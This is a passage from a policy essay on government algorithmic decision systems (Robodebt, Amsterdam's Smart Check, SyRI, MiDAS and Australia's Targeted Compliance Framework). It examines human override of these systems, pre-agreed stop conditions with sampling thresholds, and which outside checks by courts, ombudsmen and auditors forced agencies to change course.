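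The Integrated Assessment Tool shows that removing the override does not solve the blame problem. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department answered complaints about wrong results by pointing to the information assessors had entered. Assessors could therefore be blamed for a result they had no power to change.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) supports Green's doubts with experimental evidence. Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either. In interviews afterwards, professionals said that they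 put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that professionals needed guidance on when to override the system.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. But the candidates were similarly qualified, so participants gave up little by following the advice, and they had never met the applicants. An assessor who has spent up to three hours with someone has much more evidence to weigh against the computer's answer.

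*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides encouraging evidence from real decisions. It examines how workers on a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored each child's risk. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The workers did not know about the fault, but they could see other information about the family. They were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

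In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to overreact less to striking events. An agency should therefore expect some officials to be good at overriding and many to be bad at it, and should find out which are which.

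The value of an override also depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. Suppose it puts 10,000 of 100,000 people on the wrong level, and assessors correct half of those cases. If they also wrongly change 3 per cent of the 90,000 correct results, they remove 5,000 errors and add 2,700, so the total falls to 7,700. If they wrongly change more than about 5.6 per cent, the override adds more errors than it removes. If the algorithm were wrong about 30,000 people and assessors still corrected half of those cases, they could wrongly change up to about 21 per cent of the correct results before the override stopped helping.

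The department has not published the tool's error rate or the accuracy of assessors' overrides, so it has not shown that banning overrides reduces errors. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Leaving a blind man without enough care is worse than giving someone a few extra hours of cleaning, which is a reason to accept some wrong overrides.

A human step also achieves little if people use the same bad method as the software. MiDAS's fraud findings held up more often when an investigator had taken part, but reviewers still reversed some of them, and most of those relied on the same wage averaging that the software used. The manual step in Robodebt had the same weakness.

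### What a real override needs

Officials can replace the result only if the law allows it and the software and working procedures let them. Australia's aged care rules don't meet the first condition, because they tie each funding level to the algorithm's criteria. A system can also remove discretion that the law grants. In August 2025, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA*, the Ombudsman reported on job seekers' payments that were cancelled automatically without anyone checking the job seekers' circumstances.

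The escalation pathway for home care is a poor substitute for this power. If assessors can change only the answers, some will be tempted to enter answers that produce the level they think is right. That might help the person being assessed, but it would corrupt the data that the department uses to monitor the algorithm. An override avoids this problem by leaving the original answers unchanged and recording the disagreement.

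If the department decides which cases qualify for the planned review of exceptional circumstances, the system's sponsor controls access to the safeguard, much as Golightly controlled access to legal advice on Robodebt. Letting the assessor, the older person or an independent advocate start a review would avoid this. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which welcomed the planned review route, has asked for advocates to be involved.

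Officials also need enough time to disagree. From 2014, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Polish campaigners blamed a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. If accepting a result takes one click and changing it takes an hour of paperwork, most busy staff will accept it. Requiring only a short written reason and a quick second opinion to change a result should be enough in most cases.

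An official needs information that the algorithm did not use, and some idea of how it reached its answer, to know when to disagree with it. Dutch officials examining childcare benefit files could not see what had produced a high risk score, so they could not tell a good reason for suspicion from a bad one. Australian assessors usually know plenty about the person, but they learn less from a phone call than from a visit. They would also need to know which of the 622 answers affect the result. The assessor of the man with poor sight could then have explained that the algorithm had accounted for his walking but not for the dangers he couldn't see.

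Using the override must not put an official's job or an organisation's contract at risk. The department planned to monitor overrides from the first day of Support at Home. If an override broke its guidance, it would raise this with the assessment organisation as part of managing that organisation's contract. In its talking points, the department promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach", but a company that wants its contract renewed will probably conclude that it should avoid overrides. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* notes that an algorithm's apparent objectivity can also make a professional's judgement look like bias.

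Monitoring is still necessary, given the variation in the old system and the record of the bail judges. But it should test whether overrides were right instead of counting them against the people who made them. A second clinician could reassess random samples of people whose results were overridden and people whose results were not, without knowing the algorithm's result or the assessor's. Assessors whose overrides usually proved wrong could then get training or need a colleague's agreement for further overrides. The reassessments would also provide an estimate of the algorithm's error rate.

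Finally, the agency should publish how often officials override the system, by region and by type of case. When senators asked how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm, the department could not answer. A rate near zero may mean that the algorithm is excellent or, as in Poland, that staff have given up challenging its results, so readers need the second clinicians' findings alongside the rate. Publishing rates by region would also expose any inconsistency of the kind that worried Pugh, while still letting assessors correct mistakes. If assessors often override results for people with the same condition, and the second clinicians agree with them, the department should stop using the algorithm for that group until it has fixed the fault.

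## Agreeing in advance what will stop the system

An agency that discovers a fault has to decide whether to keep the system running while it looks for a fix. By then, the people deciding often have money or reputations at stake. The agency can settle the question earlier by setting a stop condition, which is a result that would require it to pause or end the system.

None of the three systems compared here had a complete stop condition. Amsterdam came closest, and it dropped its welfare fraud model within months of a bad trial. Australia's Department of Human Services kept running Robodebt through the complaints of January 2017. Another Australian department took almost ten months to pause unlawful penalties for jobseekers after lawyers warned it.

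### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the investigations they started found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, so a needless investigation burdens even people who keep their benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

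The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect. A high score sent the application to an investigator, but only staff could reject it.

The training data was unrepresentative. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

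The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It measured bias by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The team then changed how much weight the model gave to different training cases, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

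The live pilot contradicted these results. In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and the people it chose were hardly more likely to have a real problem with their application. The bias also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports suggested that the city set the score that triggered an investigation too low, which it could easily have corrected, but found no such simple explanation for the bias.

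Some of the bias may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them, or 80 men. A rate 22 per cent higher among the women would mean about 98 women. Even an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. A city needs a bigger pilot to decide whether to stop a model for bias than to learn whether the model finds more errors.

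The pilot was still worth running. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the pilot in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated most groups more equally. Both claims were based on old cases, and if the city had trusted them, it would have launched the model.

### Why the city could stop

Before the pilot, the city decided that the model should treat applicants without bias and do better than caseworkers. The model failed on both criteria, but neither had a published threshold, and nobody was obliged to act on a failure. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed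 "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

The city had little to lose by stopping. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The €2.4 million was a projection in an internal document, and there is no sign that the city had counted it in a budget. Caseworkers could go back to choosing the cases themselves. After the childcare benefits affair, keeping a biased algorithm was also politically riskier than dropping one.

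The criteria mattered because they made the city collect the evidence, but having little to lose by stopping probably did more to make the alderman act on it. If a budget had depended on the model, another year of testing would have looked like a sensible compromise. A single case cannot prove this, but Robodebt is consistent with it.

Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whose choices its own tests had found to be biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center that returning to the old process was itself a decision. The city should have held that process to the same standard as the model.

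### Robodebt in January 2017

When complaints about Robodebt peaked, nobody had written down what would count as failure. By 24 January, though, Musolino, the chief counsel at Human Services, had told her department that no existing legal advice covered the whole process. The Department of Social Services by then held two conflicting pieces of advice on income averaging.

Officials did not know how many of the debts were wrong. The minister restored a manual step but left the averaging in place, and the department kept defending the scheme.

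A useful stop condition would have required the department to stop raising debts if it could not produce signed legal advice on the process it was actually running. Musolino's reply of 21 January would have triggered that condition immediately, without anyone having to decide whether the complaints were typical or the newspapers unfair.

A condition based on errors would have taken a few weeks longer. Staff could have recalculated 400 randomly chosen debts from payslips and stopped the scheme if more than, say, 5 per cent changed. PwC's draft findings from May of that year suggest the scheme would have failed this check, with or without the restored manual step.

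The minister might have waived either condition, since further savings had been booked only a month earlier. But he would have had to do so knowingly, and a later inquiry would not have had to guess what he understood.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The third case involved much less money. Since 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other benefit requirements. After repeated failures and two reviews of whether they can cope with the requirements, they enter a "penalty zone". There they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. A third failure cancels the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

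Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel the payment at that point if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. Nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and officials never considered whether cancellation was right. By July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments in this way.

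The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful and explained how they happened. Officials at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which sets the policy, believed the new wording merely supported existing practice. DEWR's policy team assumed the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and called a discussion "critically important". It raised no further concerns after DEWR replied that no processes would change.

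Later quality checks were unlikely to find the error, because staff at both agencies assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. A stop condition based on sampled decisions would have failed for the same reason, unless reviewers had checked the decisions against the Act itself.

### Almost ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The department's secretary, its head, paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but found that the draft advice had given it enough reason to act without delay.

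If a rule had paused the system whenever a legal warning went unanswered for 30 days, the cancellations would have stopped in October 2023. They averaged about 36 a month, so roughly 300 people would have kept their payments.

The sum involved is too small to explain this delay, since four weeks of benefits for all 964 people comes to less than A$2 million. Large savings already counted in the budget give officials a reason to carry on, but officials can also be slow when little money is at stake, because waiting for final advice feels safe to them and it is the jobseekers who are harmed by the wait.

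In September 2024 DEWR paused another kind of cancellation, for people who did not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to, but the software still wrongly cancelled 45 more people's payments. Deloitte, which DEWR hired that December to review the framework, urged the department to stop the software from sending cancellations to Services Australia during a pause. An agency should test whether a pause actually stops the system before it has to rely on one.

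### Deloitte's error rate

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), reissued to correct faulty citations, could not give assurance that the framework reliably did what the law and policy required. Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever allowed for discretion. It also found that in two of the three incidents DEWR had called IT defects, the code was working as designed in 2018, but the designers had translated the rules badly.

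Deloitte nevertheless argued that the errors did not justify suspending the whole framework. It counted 1,326 people harmed by software defects over five years and compared this with more than 640,000 cases a month. It reported an error rate below 0.01 per cent, compared with 5 to 6.5 per cent when people process data by hand.

This is a poor measure. The 1,326 people are about 0.2 per cent of one month's cases, so Deloitte must have counted the same jobseekers again every month to reach its figure. Many of those jobseekers faced no penalty in a given month. Deloitte's figure also leaves out the 964 people whose payments the agencies cancelled unlawfully. The system skipped the required step in 100 per cent of cancellations under the amended rule, although officials who had considered each case might still have cancelled many of the payments.

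Deloitte had a reasonable point about scope, since a fault in one penalty does not require an agency to shut down everything else. But an agency that set a 5 per cent threshold and counted decisions as Deloitte did would never stop anything. The stopping condition has to specify which decisions to count, and the sensible choice is those that take money away from someone.

### The return of the penalties

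By March 2025 DEWR had paused four kinds of penalty. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) said the failures behind the latest pauses affected more than 10,000 people. In August 2026 the department's current secretary, Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that some penalties would return. He argued that DEWR had a responsibility to run its systems within the law Parliament had passed. He made the return conditional on successful system testing, IT changes, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards.

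On 26 October, DEWR resumed cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. It expects the other penalties, including the one that led to the 964 unlawful cancellations, to return in early 2027. The government has promised that a person will take part in key decisions and use discretion where the law requires it.

Five organisations on DEWR's own reference group objected in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). They said that DEWR had not adequately shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions or answered their questions about whether the framework was lawful, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties. According to the statement, the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments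 in a single year under the rules it was bringing back, so a small error rate could affect many more people than the 964. Cassandra Goldie of ACOSS pointed out that the digital protections framework, the safeguards Parliament required in 2022, was still not in place.

These groups want to abolish the penalties, so good test results would not change their position. Their complaint about evidence is still fair. Duggan's August conditions included no error rate, and he was to judge himself whether his department had met them. Nobody outside DEWR could tell from those conditions what result would have kept the penalties paused.

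Repairing the earlier harm took longer than it should have. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, examined how the agencies had compensated people and recommended closer oversight of the private employment services that make many of the decisions about jobseekers. In December 2025, DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The Shepparton News reported that many people had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back. DEWR brought penalties back in October 2026, the same month it planned to start inviting compensation claims from the people most likely to be eligible.

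### Writing a stop condition

A usable stop condition needs a measured quantity, a threshold, a named person who must act, and a rule that restarting requires fresh evidence. For an invented agency that issues 10,000 debt decisions a month, it might read:

Each month the auditor-general's office draws 400 debt decisions at random. Reviewers who have not seen the result decide each case again from the full evidence and the Act. If they reverse more than 5 per cent, the agency's chief counsel must halt new debts and collection within two working days. The chief counsel must also halt them if a lawyer questions the system's legality in writing and nobody produces signed advice answering the point within 30 days. The agency may restart only after it has run the repaired system on 400 new cases without sending any demands, and reviewers have reversed no more than 12.

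The size of the sample matters because of chance. The table shows how likely a single month's check is to trigger a pause.

| True share of wrong decisions | Chance of a pause with 100 cases | Chance of a pause with 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 1% |
| 5% | 38% | 44% |
| 8% | 82% | 99% |

Checking 100 cases a month would produce a false alarm about once a year for a fairly good system, and managers would soon learn to dismiss the alarms. Checking 400 makes false alarms rare and almost always catches a system that is wrong 8 per cent of the time, which here would mean mistakes affecting 800 people a month. At $300 a case, the larger sample costs $120,000 a month. The restart rule is deliberately stricter than the stopping rule. A system still wrong 5 per cent of the time would pass it only about 4 per cent of the time.

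The right threshold depends on the harm. A five per cent threshold might be tolerable for small debts that people can easily dispute, but it is far too high for cancelling someone's only income. The agency should also decide in advance what happens during a pause. People should keep their payments while a system that imposes penalties is paused. A system that pays benefits needs staff who can take over, because stopping it would also hurt people.

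The chief counsel is a better choice than the official running the programme, who would have to explain the missing savings. But Musolino's experience shows that a chief counsel can do little when acting requires the programme's consent. The condition therefore has to let chief counsels switch the system off themselves. Because the condition says "must", a cautious lawyer does not have to argue that a pause is wise.

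Ministers will reasonably object that officials should not be able to shut down a policy the government was elected to carry out. Ministers could keep the power to continue after a failed check if they sign a statement giving the error rate and their reasons, and send it to parliament the same week. Some would sign, but a minister signing in January 2017 would have had to admit that the government was collecting debts without legal advice that covered the scheme.

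## Outside checks and how long they took

When an agency won't stop a faulty system, people outside the agency have to stop it. In Australia and Michigan, claimants did this by suing. In the Netherlands, journalists and members of parliament had already exposed what the strict repayment rule did to families by the time the highest administrative court dropped it.

Robodebt continued for two years and eight months after a tribunal member first explained in a ruling why it was unlawful. The Dutch rule stayed in force for two years and two months after the national ombudsman called for compensation for a group of parents. Michigan's agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings about four months after it was sued in federal court, but by then it had been issuing them for almost two years.

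### Hundreds of rulings, one claimant at a time

Anyone with a Robodebt debt could eventually appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for free, and most who did won. The royal commission counted 431 cases from 2016 onwards in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and another 114 in which it accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

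Terry Carney, a law professor and part-time tribunal member, gave the first of five rulings against the scheme in March 2017. He concluded that averaging itself was unlawful, but his ruling bound the department only in the case before him. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where hearings and reasons were public, but it never did. At the first level both were private, so the department could lose there and keep averaging everyone else's income without the public finding out.

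The department also made the tribunal hard to reach. Carney, a former tribunal member, describes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) how claimants first had to go through two internal reviews, one of which no law required. Officials also avoided making the formal final decision that a claimant needed before appealing. He calculates that only about one in 2,000 of the scheme's 794,000 debts reached the tribunal. The commission's figure of 545 tribunal decisions would make it closer to one in 1,500.

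The manager of the appeals branch testified that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That would have been about 33 decisions per person a year. The branch did not need to read every decision to notice that the tribunal kept rejecting the method behind the department's largest debt programme.

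The rulings eventually had some effect, though indirectly. The government did not renew Carney's appointment in September 2017. The royal commission found too little evidence to infer that this was meant to prevent scrutiny. Carney was then free to criticise the scheme in public. An article he published in 2018, together with another tribunal ruling, led the Department of Social Services to ask Clayton Utz for the advice that it left in draft.

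### What the Ombudsman heard

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 January 2017 because of the volume of complaints and asked Human Services for its legal advice, according to the office's *Ombudsman Gives Evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The office also questioned Social Services, which held the 2014 advice that averaging was unlawful.

Social Services left that advice out of its first reply, on 23 February. After a second request, the department supplied it along with the favourable advice from January 2017. It said the two differed because Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns, but Human Services had changed nothing that mattered. The department did not send the instructions for the 2014 advice, which would have shown this.

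Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary who approved this reply, argued that she had nothing to gain from it because Robodebt belonged to another department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed because it thought she had reason to fear severe criticism for letting her department accept the scheme without fresh legal advice, and then for doing nothing when she learned that averaging was still in use. If the Commission was right, the pressure on her by 2017 had little to do with savings and came from the risk that an honest answer would expose her earlier failure.

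The deception does not fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. By March the office had legal advice that averaging was unlawful and a rather convenient explanation of why that no longer mattered. Richard Glenn, the acting ombudsman, testified that he had doubts about the department's advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). His draft report included questions about legality that were missing from the final version in April. The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt* reported that Louise Macleod, a senior investigator, had tried to persuade him to include her team's concerns about averaging.

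The royal commission concluded that the published report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. A weak outside check can therefore be worse than none, because a system's defenders can cite it. When the office raised the legal question again in 2018, the department replied that averaging used the best available evidence, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, and the scheme continued.

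### Masterton and Amato

Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The following month, government lawyers advised that averaging was unlawful. Instead of letting the court rule, the department then recalculated her debt from her actual income and found that she owed nothing, which ended the test case.

Craig Storen, a former general manager at Human Services, told the royal commission that the department had still considered averaging valid. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), Commissioner Catherine Holmes asked him, "why not proceed on that basis in the Federal Court?" The department had used the same tactic in the tribunal, where it gave up individual debts to protect the scheme.

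Wiping out the debt did not end the case that Deanna Amato brought in June 2019. The government had already taken her tax refund to pay a debt based on averaged income, so there was still a dispute about whether it had been entitled to take the money. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and eight days later it agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

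No judge decided a contested case about Robodebt's legality. The government conceded because it expected to lose, as it had since March. Carney is still right that the courts ended the scheme, in the sense that only court cases had forced the government to either defend averaging in public or drop it.

The court itself was not especially slow either. The government conceded five months after Amato's claim, whereas Masterton's claim came more than three and a half years after the scheme began. Carney points to a 1977 case in which the High Court ruled within months on the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefits to school leavers over the summer. But few people will take a government to court over a debt of a few thousand dollars, and a department can make the wait much longer by settling each case privately.

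Lawyers filed the class action in the same month as the concession, so it did little to stop the averaging. Its main achievement was to cover everyone affected. The government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin.

### The Dutch court that changed its mind

In August 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman reported on 232 families who had used the same childcare agency. The tax administration had stopped their allowances on suspicion of fraud and left them waiting, some for years, for a proper decision. The ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation, but the families then waited more than two years for the compensation.

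Going to court did not help most parents. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, had long accepted that parents who could not prove they had paid their full personal contribution had no right to any of the allowance. Lower courts generally ruled the same way, and each judgment in the tax administration's favor made the next parent's case harder.

The Council of State reversed its position on 23 October 2019, although the law had not changed. It held that the administration could base the allowance on the costs a parent had actually paid, and had to consider whether full repayment was disproportionate. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

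By the time the court changed course, the affair was already a political crisis. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had been publishing documents and parents' stories, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had kept asking for information that ministers were slow to provide. When parents obtained their own files late in 2019, officials had blacked out many pages. It is hard to know whether the court would have changed course without this publicity, but it had shown little sign of doing so before.

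Parliament eventually used a stronger power when a committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. The committee published its findings in December as "Unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned four weeks later.

### Stopping MiDAS and paying for it

In Michigan, claimants and the United Auto Workers union filed their federal suit in April 2015. By the end of August the agency had stopped issuing fraud findings that no person had looked at. Under a settlement in early 2017, it agreed to review earlier findings and refund people it had wrongly penalised.

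The state's auditor general published audits of the agency in 2016, after the automatic findings had stopped. The auditors could document problems, such as callers who could not reach anyone, but had no power to order refunds.

Compensation took far longer. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had seized, brought a separate class action in state court in September 2015. Claimants had six months to give notice of a claim, and two years later Michigan's Court of Appeals threw the case out as too late because it counted from the date of the fraud finding. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the six months began when the state took the money. Many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their money, so under the earlier ruling the deadline would have passed before they knew they had a claim.

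The state then argued that people could not sue it for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in July 2022, and the US$20 million settlement followed in October. If one more judge had sided with the state, the claimants would probably have got nothing beyond their refunds.

### SyRI

The Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) looked for welfare fraud by combining records from several agencies. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. The Information Bureau replaced names with codes, compared the records with a risk model and sent suspicious cases to the social affairs ministry for a second analysis. The government kept the model secret but gave a few examples of what might count against someone, including a sharp rise in a bank balance or having several garages and vehicles.

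*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how little resistance the plan met. In 2014, the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, objected that the plan barely limited the personal data officials could collect. The government largely ignored these objections, and parliament passed the legislation without debate.

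Six organisations, including privacy groups and a large trade union, went to court over SyRI in 2018. Both sides agreed that it interfered with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state therefore had to show that the interference served a legitimate purpose and was necessary in a democratic society. The district court in The Hague accepted the purpose, saying that fighting welfare fraud was important and that using new technology for it made sense.

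The court ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation failed the test of necessity because, given how much data the system could use, it did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. The state had given the judges no more information about the risk model, the algorithm or the ministry's second analysis than it had already published, so they could not check whether the indicators were sound or whether the system discriminated. People also had no good way of finding out why the system had picked them. The government did not appeal.

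Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the ruling had limited direct effect on other systems because the court tied it closely to SyRI's own circumstances. It was also slow if measured from the warnings of 2014. But the case itself took only about two years, and it ended SyRI when officials had used it in just a handful of projects. The organisations could challenge the legislation itself, so they didn't have to wait until thousands of families had received false debts and then find one willing to sue.

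### Rotterdam's audit

Rotterdam had used a machine-learning model since 2017 to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. In April 2021 the city's audit office reported that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data, such as information about language skills, could bias its results. The city suspended the model later that year.

Nobody could have forced Rotterdam to do this. But Dutch municipal auditors have a legal right to see their city's records, so the audit office did not have to rely on officials' voluntary cooperation, as the Australian Ombudsman did in practice. The timing also helped, since the Dutch cabinet had resigned over the childcare affair three months earlier. As in Amsterdam, the city could go back to choosing cases in other ways, and it had no large recoveries to write off.

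### Which checks agencies could ignore

In this table, the signal is the date of the first ruling or report, or the date on which somebody filed the lawsuit.

| Check | Signal | Effect on the system or its victims | Could the agency ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: tribunal rulings | From 2016 | Individual debts only | Yes, for everyone else |
| Robodebt: Ombudsman's inquiry | April 2017 | Minor fixes in 2017 | Yes |
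| Robodebt: Masterton and Amato | February and June 2019 | Averaging stopped, November 2019 | Only while it could settle each case |
| Robodebt: class action | November 2019 | Settlement, November 2020 | No |
| Dutch affair: national ombudsman | August 2017 | Compensation from late 2019 | Yes |
| Dutch affair: Council of State | October 2019 | Strict rule ended at once | No |
| Dutch affair: questioning under oath | November 2020 | Cabinet resigned, January 2021 | No |
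| MiDAS: federal suit | April 2015 | Automatic findings stopped, August 2015 | No |
| MiDAS: state audits | 2016 | Came after the automatic findings had stopped | Yes |
| MiDAS: Bauserman | September 2015 | Settlement, October 2022 | No |
| SyRI: court judgment | 2018 | System ended, February 2020 | No |
| Rotterdam: audit | April 2021 | Model suspended later in 2021 | Yes, but it did not |

Agencies mostly changed course when a court could make a binding ruling that covered everyone affected, or when someone could compel officials to hand over documents and testify. Reports that relied on the agency's cooperation had much less effect. Twelve checks, chosen because they belong to well-known cases, can't prove a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a department can answer a recommendation with a promise and a few small fixes, which cost much less than giving up the savings.

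The power to bind an agency does little good if the people holding it agree with the agency or see the problem as somebody else's. The Council of State could have ruled against the repayments years before 2019, but it upheld them. The 114 tribunal decisions that accepted averaging are a milder example. The royal commission found that the members who made them, unlike Carney, had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

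A government can also lose in court and change very little. Carney cites Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, which produced large swings in payments because of how it assigned earnings to months. After courts ruled against the government, it successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. This argument is stronger the bigger the system is when a court reviews it, which is another reason to want checks that work early.

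Rotterdam is the best counterexample, and Australia has a partial one. Until 2020, Australia's welfare agency wrongly apportioned earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit periods, which produced at least 100,000 incorrect payments. When a senior tribunal panel ruled against the method in 2024, the government suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. The Robodebt royal commission had reported only a year earlier, and ministers wanted to avoid a repeat. The courts later interpreted the law more favourably to the government than the panel had, so the pause also shows that an agency can stop collecting debts while it appeals without losing anything if it wins.

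### Evidence and the outcome of disputes

If the ability to compel evidence matters so much, people who obtain evidence about an algorithm should win more often. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), by an independent researcher, examines 168 legal and regulatory disputes from 2012 to 2025 over algorithmic decisions in areas including hiring, credit and welfare. Stewart sorted the disputes by whether the challengers had obtained evidence of how the system behaved, such as its inputs and outputs, and compared the results.

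Among the 120 disputes that had ended, people with full or partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 per cent), while people without access succeeded in one of 11. Success included a favourable judgment, a formal regulatory finding or a settlement of at least US$50,000.

The gap is very large, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had access. Stewart thinks it is almost certainly due to selection, since weak cases may never reach the stage where the other side has to produce evidence. His coding probably widens the gap too. In borderline cases he recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims were only general. People with a specific claim tend to have a better case. Stewart did all the coding alone and checked it only against his own second attempt.

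The figure for people without access is especially uncertain, because 17 of the 28 disputes in that group were unresolved. If half of those succeed, the rate will rise from 9 per cent to about a third.

Even full evidence about an algorithm does not help claimants if the law does not recognise their complaint. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had such evidence and lost every time, because a US law known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

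The burden of proof also matters. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of a secret risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis. The court acknowledged that the secrecy was a problem, but Loomis could not show that his score was wrong without seeing how the software had produced it. The judges in the SyRI case knew similarly little about how that system worked, but the state lost because it had to justify the system. A rule that puts this burden on the agency could therefore help people who never get to see the model.

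Robodebt claimants who reached the tribunal had payslips, a hearing and a good chance of winning. But their wins applied only to their own cases, and better evidence would not have changed that.

### Carney's case for systemic remedies

Carney's central argument is that individual appeals can't keep up with automation. Officials working by hand had raised about 20,000 debts of this kind a year, and Robodebt raised as many in a week. Carney accepts that Australia has repaired much of its system for individual complaints. The tribunal that replaced the old one in 2024 can publish its reasons in important welfare cases, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about problems that affect many people.

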